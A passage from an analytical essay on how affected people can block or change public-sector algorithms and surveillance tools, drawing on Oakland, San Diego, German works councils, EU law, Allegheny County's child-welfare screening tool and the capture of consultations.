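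The commission has also struggled to get the information it needs. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice went to court over alleged breaches of the ordinance, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. The commission consisted of nine volunteers, with no full-time staff to follow up with city departments. If each volunteer gave five hours a month, they would have 45 hours between them, little more than one employee's working week, to examine every surveillance tool in a large city. A police department can avoid scrutiny from such a body by responding slowly, without openly refusing its requests.

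Surveillance has continued under the ordinance. In December 2025 the council voted 7–1 for a $2.25 million contract to keep using nearly 300 Flock Safety cameras. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reports that the city still had not signed the contract in August 2026. The delay leaves the cameras in an odd legal position, but it is not much of a victory for their opponents.

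### Votes on Flock cameras

Flock's cameras read the number plate of every passing vehicle and store it in a database that police can search. San Diego had 500 streetlight cameras linked to this system until November 2026, when the city council voted to stop using it. The city appears to be the largest in America to have shut down such a network.

The city had been through a similar dispute before. About a decade ago it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to monitor traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and they began using the footage in 2018. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by a group that works with immigrants and refugees, describes how privacy and civil rights campaigners and technology experts fought the cameras together. The whole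 network stopped operating in the late summer of 2020, but the city's contract with Flock took effect three years later.

By 2026 the campaigners had a better opportunity. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council reviews each technology every year and can change or cancel its permission. The council let Flock continue in 2025, but opposition then grew, partly because of the federal government's crackdown on immigration. On 13 October, Councilman Stephen Whitburn changed sides. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* that opponents now had a majority.

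Their position grew stronger when it emerged that police had used the system to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said the tracking was part of a misconduct investigation and that its policy allowed it. Two more council members withdrew their support for the system, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto by the mayor, though he said he wouldn't veto the decision. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the vote on 16 November followed several hours of testimony, nearly all of it against Flock. All seven members present voted to end the police's use of the system.

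Opponents had a majority before the scandal broke, so the campaign deserves much of the credit. The yearly review helped because campaigners didn't have to persuade anyone to hold a vote on whether to continue. But they still had to win the vote, and the same review had gone against them a year earlier. The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras, but it kept dozens of other surveillance tools.

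San Diego also provides some of the better evidence in favour of cameras. Police used footage from the first network to investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant. Footage from the network also showed a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and it later helped convict the deputy. Someone worried about police abusing their power could reasonably want a camera there.

Elsewhere in California, the results have been mixed. The small city of Albany turned down a new Flock contract in September, although it would have meant fewer cameras (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). Alameda County, which includes Albany and Oakland, had extended its Flock contract by a 3–2 vote in June (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). San Francisco's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*).

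A decision to stop using a system also has to be carried out. In San Diego, all but two police administrators had lost access by noon the next day, and within the week Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. The city is working with the company to erase the data, except what police had already saved as evidence. In El Cerrito, near Albany, the cameras were still up in August, past the deadline for Flock to remove them, according to *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline* (Bailey, 2026). A city that wants to be able to stop a system should put a removal date in the original contract, with a penalty for missing it.

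### Do official records leave out refusals?

Pandey and Saxena have a general explanation for why objections so often change little. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records how many meetings it held, how many people came and what topics they raised. It chooses these categories before anyone has spoken. A worry about data security fits them easily, but a demand to scrap the system doesn't, nor does a resident's account of living under constant surveillance. The record therefore keeps only the comments that don't constrain the agency, even if every official is sincere. They call this the "legibility trap", building on James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*.

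The researchers studied 22 documents about Detroit, Oakland and Allegheny County. They checked whether residents appear as speakers in each document, how it describes residents' contribution and the reasons for the decision, and where it mentions residents. They also looked for points that campaigners had made elsewhere but the official text omits. For example, an Allegheny County document says that six meetings were held about the county's tool but doesn't report what anyone said at them.

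This is a plausible account of how paperwork can hide a refusal, but the evidence doesn't support a claim as broad as theirs. Their main source for the 2020 hearing in Detroit is a public radio report, which quotes Petty's objection but is a journalist's selection, not the council's own record. They argue that the council turned her criticism of racial surveillance into a preference that it could weigh against public safety. But the council's vote against her objection doesn't show that it filtered the objection out, since it may have understood her and disagreed.

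They also chose the three cases to show different forms of the trap, so the cases can't show how common it is. The two of them discussed and settled their differences over how to classify the documents, but did not measure how often they had agreed. They say a well-designed participatory project that made an agency answerable for a working AI system without any outside legal authority would prove them wrong, and they found none in the research they reviewed.

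Amsterdam is a fairer test because it was not one of their cases. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check and notes that the city later discontinued the algorithm, but doesn't mention that the council had asked it to. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* presents the project as an example of how civil servants have involved citizens and also omits the objection. The Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, a claim the pilot did not support.

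These pages fit the theory well because they include the advice and omit the refusal. But the same site's account of how the project ended seems to overstate the role of the council's concerns in stopping Smart Check. Web pages meant to encourage participation would probably omit an awkward letter anyway, whatever categories the city used. The city was also open in other ways, immediately giving Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documents when it asked for them.

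Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the trap. They give four reasons: the law allowed for a refusal before any particular dispute began, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the police had to justify the technology, and they had to report on it every year. San Diego supports the first and last reasons, because the council had to consider a question every year and opponents could answer no. It is better evidence for their advice about laws than for their theory about records, since the opponents won by shifting votes.

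Pandey and Saxena also want agencies to publish every demand not to deploy a system. This would be cheap and would help test their theory. Some cities could publish each demand with a written answer, while similar cities kept their present records. If the first group rejected just as many demands as the second, poor records were probably not the main obstacle.

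## Which legal powers let affected people block or change a system?

In Amsterdam, Detroit and Oakland, people who objected to an AI system had to persuade politicians. Some laws, however, give affected people powers of their own. The table lists these powers from strongest to weakest.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | If the sides disagree | Use on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German co-determination | An elected works council | The employer wants technology that can monitor staff | A conciliation board decides | Routine |
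| Free, prior and informed consent | An Indigenous people, through its own institutions | A law or project that affects the people or their land | Depends on the country; often the state decides | Apparently no court case yet |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Workers' representatives, and each worker in their own case | A new or changed system, or a decision such as a suspension | The platform decides, and workers can go to court | Only just due in national law |
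| EU AI Act | Mainly the operator and regulators | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a harmful decision | The operator decides, unless a regulator steps in | Main rules don't apply yet |

### German works councils

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this as covering any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it confirmed that even an attendance list in Excel counts.

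An employer who goes ahead without the works council's agreement risks a court order to stop. If talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. A labour court appoints the chair if the two sides can't agree on one. The chair stays out of the first vote and joins the second if the first produces no majority. The board's ruling has the force of an agreement between the two sides. So the council can stop an employer from acting alone, but it can't refuse forever, because the chair may vote with the employer.

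This happened at a German insurance company that wanted statistics on its claims handlers' workload. The conciliation board approved a system that recorded the individual steps of their work throughout the day. The works council challenged the ruling, and in 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck it down. The court held that permanently monitoring nearly everything the handlers did seriously interfered with their personality rights, and that the company's interest in comparing workloads did not justify it. The employees' bargaining power therefore got them a hearing, and their personality rights limited what the board could approve.

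The power covers employee monitoring and little else about AI. In January 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The court refused because employees used the tool through private accounts, where the employer could not see what they did. The insurer's customers, whose claims the handlers were processing, had no say in the workload system. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, although those that do are mostly larger and employ roughly two in five workers.

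### Indigenous peoples' consent

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on governments to consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them or approving projects on their land. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means that people know what they are agreeing to.

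Governments disagree about what happens when a people refuses consent. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and many states read it as requiring them to seek consent in good faith but allowing them to proceed without it. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further, holding that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent, not just consult them, before approving large projects with a major impact on their territory.

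Australia's Northern Territory has one of the clearest rules on deadlock. Under a 1976 federal law, a mining company generally can't explore Aboriginal land unless the traditional owners consent through a land council. If they refuse, the company normally has to wait five years before asking again. The federal government can override the refusal, but it must publicly proclaim that the national interest requires exploration.

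No Indigenous people seems to have used this principle in court to stop an algorithm. It could apply where a system depends on access to land or on a community's knowledge, as the drones did in Kakadu. Its most useful feature for AI is that consent must be "prior", because asking before anyone signs a contract would make refusal much easier. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that project funding and timelines assume a technical product at the end, which makes it hard for even a well-run participatory process to end in a decision not to build. In one Danish project, data scientists set out to profile individual jobseekers, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation.

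### Platform workers in the EU

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The apps assign jobs, set pay and sometimes cut workers off. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of them at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing.

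The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive has separate provisions for individual decisions and for the rules behind them. Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can ask for a review of an important decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a monitoring or decision-making system. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect people, with the representatives taking part. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

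These duties are strong, but they give workers no veto, so a platform can hear objections to a new pay formula and still introduce it the next day. The duty to consult also covers only people who legally count as employees, which is one reason the directive makes it easier to claim that status. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights* cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors.

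A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) adds that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

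In Germany, the chamber that represents the states asked the federal government for a bill and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting. Such a ban also matters for control of the algorithm, because a works council at a subcontractor would have little power over the platform whose software assigns the jobs.

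Courts and regulators have already acted without the directive. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers automatically. Both decisions addressed a rule that affected many people, not just one person's result, but they came after the harm had occurred.

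### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments and companies use in welfare, hiring, policing and lending. Article 14 requires developers to build such a system so that a human overseer can disregard its output or stop it, but the operator chooses the overseer. The operator must also suspend the system if using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A benefit applicant can complain to a regulator but can't order a suspension herself.

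Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies and some private operators, such as lenders that score people's credit, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and send the results to a regulator. The Act does not require them to involve anyone affected. Recital 96 states that operators "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but a recital explains the law and creates no duty. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which is the closest the Act comes to participation.

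Outside help might improve these assessments. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas and found that many do not know how to assess its risks systematically. *Proposing PaFRIA* describes a version of the assessment that involves affected people and that an operator could adopt voluntarily.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if an operator uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms her. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help her challenge the decision elsewhere, but Article 86 doesn't let her reverse it.

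Most of these rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as welfare and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For a system already in use on those dates, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that launches a fraud model in 2027 could have until 2030, while a private lender that doesn't significantly change its scoring model might never have to comply.

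Under the amendment, Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it isn't clear whether anyone can use the right before then. Some countries may also have nobody to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several countries have yet to appoint regulators for some AI systems.

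### What an override has to settle in advance

An agreement that simply gave tenants "a veto" over the housing office's repair queue would leave most of the difficult questions open, including what their silence means. Under German law, a works council that doesn't reply to a proposal for monitoring technology has not agreed to it, so the employer must keep negotiating or go to the conciliation board. But when the employer wants to hire someone, the council has a week to object, and silence counts as consent. The difference makes sense because a rule affects many people for years, while a single hire can't wait long. Tenants' silence could similarly count as consent to one urgent repair but not to new weights for the queue.

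The agreement must also say who can start the process. Any tenant should be able to challenge a decision about her own home, but one person shouldn't be able to suspend the queue for everyone. In a town with 2,000 tenants, the office could require a vote if the association's committee asked for one or if 100 tenants (5 per cent) signed a petition. A change to the weights or the scoring should trigger a vote automatically, because otherwise tenants would have to find out about the change before they could ask for a vote.

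Affected people also need the documents and test results, and someone who can understand them. When a German employer proposes a hire, the works council has a week to respond, which begins only once it has the required information, so withholding papers delays the hire. A similar rule would have helped Oakland's privacy commission. Since 2021, German law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, and the employer pays. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms with more than 250 workers in a country pay the reasonable costs of an expert for the workers' representatives. A tenants' association might benefit more from a part-time analyst whom the office pays but cannot dismiss than from several extra committee seats.

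Time limits stop either side from winning by delay. The tenants might have six weeks from receiving the full documents, followed by four weeks for an arbitrator. Emergencies need an exception, but a narrow one. Under German case law, a rush order doesn't release an employer from co-determination, though a fire or flood may. The exception in the tenants' agreement should be just as narrow, and narrower than the one in Detroit's surveillance ordinance.

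Finally, an operator that wants to be able to stop a system has to pay in advance for a fallback to use while it is suspended. In matters that a conciliation board can settle, an expired German works agreement continues to apply until a new one replaces it. An AI system could likewise return to its last approved version. That fails if the old version is the problem, or if the agency has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand.

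### A ledger that links objections to changes

Even a well-designed veto is of little use if the operator can agree to a change and later undo it unnoticed. To prevent this, Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger". It records each contribution, such as a complaint or a workshop comment, and links it to the change the developers say they made in response. Each change comes with a test that anyone with access can repeat on later versions of the system. The ledger is designed so that people can add entries but can't rewrite old ones unnoticed.

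In the repair queue, the office kept the tenants' weights but got around them by changing how it scored waiting time. If the ledger had contained a test requiring Home B to rank above Home A, the new version would have failed it. A "capability voucher" could then let the tenants' representative pause the queue until the office fixed the problem. Contributors could also earn credits when their tests catch later faults, and the operator might convert those credits into pay.

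Mushkani compared the proposal with the published records of four urban AI projects. Only one reported how it paid participants, and none fully documented which contribution had led to which change. The comparison is good evidence of gaps in the records, but it doesn't show that a ledger would give people more influence, and nobody has tested one in a working public service. Mushkani also states that the ledger is not a legal instrument, so a voucher can pause a system only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it.

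Some objections don't fit the ledger's format. The Amsterdam council's demand to stop Smart Check could go in the ledger, but no test on a later version would satisfy it, because the council wanted no later version. A detailed record of who complained could also expose people who depend on the agency, although the design allows pseudonyms. A ledger looks most useful as a condition of a contract that already gives affected people a veto. Without a veto, the operator could record their objections and still ignore them.

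### The case against a binding veto

Delay can cause harm. Suppose new software would get 50 urgent repairs a month done a week sooner. If the tenants and the office argue over it for six months, 300 households wait an extra week. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises Himmelreich's objections to democratising AI, including that participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions.

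The more groups that have a veto, the harder it is to change anything. If ten groups each have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A group that knows its consent is essential can also demand something unrelated in return. German employers complain that works councils do this, for example by agreeing to overtime only in exchange for a concession on another matter.

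People affected by the same system may also want opposite things. Parents reported to a child-welfare hotline have good reasons to want control of the screening tool. But the children it is meant to protect are affected too, and they can't vote. If the parents vetoed a tool that found dangerous homes more reliably than staff could, the harm would fall on children who had no say in the veto. An elected council at least answers to everyone in the county, and it is fair to ask why a smaller group should be able to overrule it.

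Majorities can also use their power to discriminate. There is strong evidence of this from Switzerland, where some towns used to vote on individual applications for citizenship. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that the share of "no" votes was about 40 per cent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of Europe. Where applicants came from mattered more than how well they spoke the language. A tenants' association could do the same thing less openly by voting to give points for every year a household has lived in the town.

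### Limits that answer some of these objections

In 2003 Switzerland's highest court ruled against secret ballots on citizenship because rejected applicants are entitled to reasons. Many towns then gave the decision to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner later found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent once politicians decided instead of voters. They attribute the rise largely to the fact that politicians had to justify rejections and courts could review them. A tenants' veto should carry the same duty to give reasons, and no vote should be able to override certain rules, such as a ban on weights that disadvantage an ethnic group without good cause.

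Courts can also enforce limits like these against operators. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The lawsuit, brought by campaign groups and two citizens, took nearly two years, so courts are better suited to checking how a veto is used than to replacing it.

Supermajority rules can reduce hold-up, depending on whether the supermajority is needed to approve a change or to block it. In the example with ten groups, requiring only eight to accept, instead of all ten, raises the chance of approval from 35 to about 93 per cent. But if two thirds of tenants must approve a change, just over a third can block it, while a rule that two thirds must vote to block it protects the operator. The choice should depend on whether wrongly approving a change would be worse than wrongly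 blocking it. It is reasonable to make approval hard for a new power to cut off benefits, and to make blocking hard for a correction that everyone expects to reduce errors.

A veto can also be temporary. Nunavut's wildlife board can make a minister reconsider and give reasons twice, and a German works council can force an employer into arbitration. Both arrangements leave little power to hold out for an unrelated favour, because the other side knows the refusal will end. But the minister or the neutral chair of the arbitration may still impose a system that people strongly reject.

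The objection about delay holds only if the new system is better than what it replaces. In Amsterdam it apparently wasn't, and stopping it earlier would have saved money. The wider evidence on co-determination is also fairly reassuring. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer, found zero or small positive effects on firms and workers. One of their explanations is that these laws give workers little authority, so the finding doesn't show that a much stronger veto would be harmless.

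Maas and Moreno Inglés reply to Himmelreich that democratic participation is worth its drawbacks because people can no longer opt out of AI, and they want affected groups to be able to refuse a system. They call the inability to opt out "coercion", which stretches the word. But Himmelreich's argument leaves room for a veto where people most need one. He accepts that coercive power can justify the drawbacks of democratic participation, and that AI is coercive in sectors that already coerce people, such as public administration and the courts. Welfare investigations and police surveillance fall within those sectors.

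A good arrangement for those systems would let affected people block a new or changed rule, with reasons and a deadline. If the disagreement lasts, they could send it to a neutral arbitrator, whose ruling a court could review. A permanent veto over the whole system is harder to justify when other people depend on the system. Such a veto is more reasonable when the system is new, a tested fallback exists, and the people a veto would harm have a vote or a representative.

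## Who speaks for the affected, and who captures the process?

Whoever picks the person who holds a veto gains some control over the result. In Allegheny County, the agency that runs the child-welfare screening tool also decided who would speak for the community about it.

When someone phones the county's hotline about a child, a call screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county has used it since August 2016 for all but the most serious reports, which state law requires it to investigate. The current model estimates the chance that a judge will remove the child from home within two years, and turns this into a score from 1 to 20. The first version drew on 21 sources of records, including publicly funded mental-health care and county jail bookings.

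Staff can override the tool. In its first full year, supervisors investigated only 63 per cent of the referrals it had marked as "mandatory". When a glitch produced wrong scores that year, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, according to a research summary by the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Families can't override the tool, and even the investigators and the courts can't see the score. Hiding it stops it from prejudicing later decisions but also leaves parents with no score to contest.

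### Who attended the meetings

Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) calls community engagement "a priority" and describes six meetings about the tool, which scores families. At three early meetings, the county collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". It then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three open meetings. Pandey and Saxena searched the official papers and found that the scored families appeared only as data and not as participants.

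The evaluation of how the county introduced the tool fits their account. The consultants interviewed 23 administrators and call-screening staff before the launch and a dozen people four months after it. Half of the dozen worked in the child-welfare office, and the others were a family court judge and people from service providers, advocacy groups and foundations.

Two pieces of evidence qualify the finding. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) lists "consumer groups" among the audiences for the presentations. In social services, "consumers" usually means the people who receive the services, so some parents may have attended. The head of KidsVoice, which represents children in the child-welfare system, also told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several meetings and that people took the comments seriously. But he spoke for children, whose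 interests can conflict with those of a parent under investigation.

The county could clearly find parents to consult. From 2017 it talked to groups of families, as well as professionals, about Hello Baby, a later programme that uses data to offer families support. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) reports that the county used all of their input. Parents may be easier to recruit for a programme that offers help than for one that can lead to an investigation, even though they have more at stake in the latter.

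### The argument over racial gaps

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates that if the county had used the score alone to decide whom to investigate, it would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in an *Extended Analysis*.

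| Who or what decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The score alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The middle row depends on the threshold. It assumes that the county would investigate every child with a high score, which is 58 per cent of all the children and more than workers investigated. If the county had investigated only children with "mandatory" scores, the gap would have been 11.7 points. Workers' discretion narrowed the gap under either threshold. But the first and last rows are almost the same, so on these figures the tool and the workers together barely changed the overall gap.

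The county's claim that the tool reduced disparities relies on a different comparison. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared the change in the racial gap among referrals that the tool scored with the change among referrals it didn't affect. According to the county's summary of an earlier version, the gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Among children the county investigated, the gap in removals from home fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Two of the three researchers had helped build the tool, but Stanford evaluators hired by the county also found smaller gaps, as did a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which access to the scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk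 children.

Both sets of results can be right. Black children tend to have higher scores, so a tool that directs investigations towards high scores widens the overall gap, even if workers now treat Black and white children with the same score more alike. Stapleton told the Associated Press that the county's strong statements about accuracy and disparity were misleading (carried by WHYY as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*). There is fairly good evidence that the tool led workers to treat similar cases more equally, but much weaker evidence that fewer Black families were investigated.

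None of this settles whether families should have a say. Stapleton and others also held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, and most of the comments on such tools were negative. Allegheny County DHS replied that the concerns "did not appear justified", pointing out that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair answer to the worry that the tool widens those gaps, but participants also wanted the money to go to families and families to be more involved in decisions about such tools. A study of accuracy can't refute these claims, because they are about priorities and power.

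### Four ways to choose representatives

An election gives representatives the clearest mandate, if people vote. In the American anti-poverty programme of the 1960s, several cities held special elections for poor residents to choose members of local boards. Daniel Patrick Moynihan's *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969) gives the turnout as 2.7 per cent in Philadelphia and 0.7 per cent in Los Angeles. When turnout is this low, a candidate can win with the support of a large family or a church. A parent standing for a child-welfare panel would also have to tell her neighbours that someone had reported her.

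People chosen by lottery don't have to campaign, but they can decline to take part. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned, sent invitations to 30,000 households in 2019. About 1,700 people volunteered (fewer than 6 per cent), and the organisers drew 110 members from this group to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and views on climate change. Quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measures, such as confidence or trust in officials, and families who have been through an investigation may have little of either.

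Operators of AI systems have one advantage in recruiting affected people, because they know whom they have scored. Allegheny County could draw names from its own referrals instead of from the general public. If it invited 2,000 people and 5 per cent agreed, it would have 100 volunteers for perhaps 20 seats. It would have to be careful with the invitations, because a letter that mentions a report of abuse could put someone in danger if the abuser opens it.

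Most AI researchers recruit participants through existing organisations. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited a system's users or the people who labelled its data, and the researchers usually decided whom to approach. One project, on a tool for healthcare workers, left out patients because they were hard to reach and less directly connected to the system. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One said that if you stay too close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests."

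An organisation can offer things a lottery can't, such as a memory of past disputes and staff who can read a contract. But it may depend on the agency for money. A charity that runs parenting classes for the county has a reason not to campaign against the county's software, even if it sincerely cares about parents.

An open invitation costs the least and probably attracts the least representative group. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, matched the people who spoke at planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts towns with voter records. Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. Only about 15 per cent spoke in favour of the new housing under discussion. Most of the people who might have lived in it had no reason to know about the meeting. The New England herring workshops had the same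 weakness.

For a system like Allegheny's, choosing members by lottery from the people the tool has scored looks like the best starting point, with an independent organisation to advise them. The lottery makes it harder for the agency to pick agreeable parents, and the organisation makes up for the members' lack of experience.

### Capture by local elites

Elite capture happens when the better-off or better-connected members of a community take over a process meant for everyone. Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed close to 500 studies of participation and decentralisation for the World Bank in *Localizing Development* (2013). They found that people who took part in local decisions tended to be richer, better educated, of higher status and more often male than people who didn't. Capture was worse in places that were remote, poor or very unequal. Mansuri and Rao distinguish participation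 that people organise themselves from participation that a government or donor sets up, and they found little sign that the second kind builds lasting cohesion.

In 2008 Tanzania's government handed out vouchers for subsidised seed and fertiliser, and villages helped decide who received them. Lei Pan and Luc Christiaensen (2012), in *Who Is Vouching for the Input Voucher?*, found that about 60 per cent of the vouchers in the part of Kilimanjaro they studied went to elected village officials. This harmed the programme's targeting most in the more unequal and remote communities.

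In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas and colleagues (2019) found much less of this problem in Indonesia. In the trial of the larger cash programme, they randomly varied how much control local leaders had over the village meetings. They also examined who was receiving benefits from existing programmes. Relatives of people with formal posts, such as village heads, were at most about 8 percentage points more likely to benefit from some programmes. Informal leaders were less likely to benefit than other villagers.

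Elite capture had little effect on the poor. In a village of 100 households where 15 belong to officials or their relatives, which is about the highest share in the data, an advantage of 8 points would give those 15 households roughly one extra place between them. They are also only about 9 per cent richer than their neighbours, so giving that place to someone else would not help the poor much. Alatas and colleagues estimated that ending elite capture would raise the programmes' welfare gains by less than one per cent.

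An earlier version of the paper traced most of the favouritism to the point where officials hand out benefits, and little of it to how the lists are drawn up. So a fair public meeting can still lead to unfair results if nobody watches what happens afterwards. The same would be true of an AI system whose weights a panel had approved.

Gender, like wealth and office, can give some people an advantage in local decisions. Of 124 published case studies of small-scale fisheries, 75 report women's role in management. Women were excluded in 22 of these and had a limited role in 39, together 81 per cent. They took an active part in the other 14. Many meetings were in the evening, when women were cooking or looking after children, and in parts of Madagascar women who did attend felt that the older men did not respect their opinions. In the Solomon Islands, a community left women out of the discussion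 before it closed a stretch of water where mainly women fished. Researchers chose which cases to write about, so the true share could be different, but a fisheries board can clearly represent "the community" while giving women little or no say.

### Capture by organised interests

Companies and campaign groups have the resources to take part every time. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 public comments on about 30 proposed US federal rules. Agencies tended to change the final rules as business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for anyone else. Business comments may have contained better technical information, which would be a good reason to act on them. But the people affected by an AI system can rarely supply such information about it.

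Software has made it easy to imitate a crowd. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments in favor of repeal, often using real people's names without permission. A college student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

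Those comments mostly reused stock text, so they were easy to recognise as part of a campaign. A language model can word each comment differently, which makes a campaign harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a now very outdated model to write 1,001 different comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments it received. People he asked to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard them.

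In a real case in 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed limits on gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, which sells AI-assisted campaigning. The agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written anything. Its board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. Board members had other reasons to hesitate, including the cost to households, so it is unclear whether the emails changed the outcome.

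Volume matters less when officials read comments for their arguments instead of counting them, but it matters a great deal when a petition can force a vote on suspending a system, as in the tenants' agreement. A housing office can check signatures against its list of tenants. A city can't as easily verify the signatures of people who walk past a police camera, and strict identity checks would put off those who fear the police most.

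### Capture by the agency and by researchers

An agency can control a consultation without faking anything, by choosing the participants, setting the agenda and writing the record. In Allegheny County, staff presented the tool to outsiders and discussed privacy and racial disparities with them, but they were explaining a decision the county had already made. They reassured people that the tool used only data the county already held. A parent might have objected to any use of her mental-health records for this purpose.

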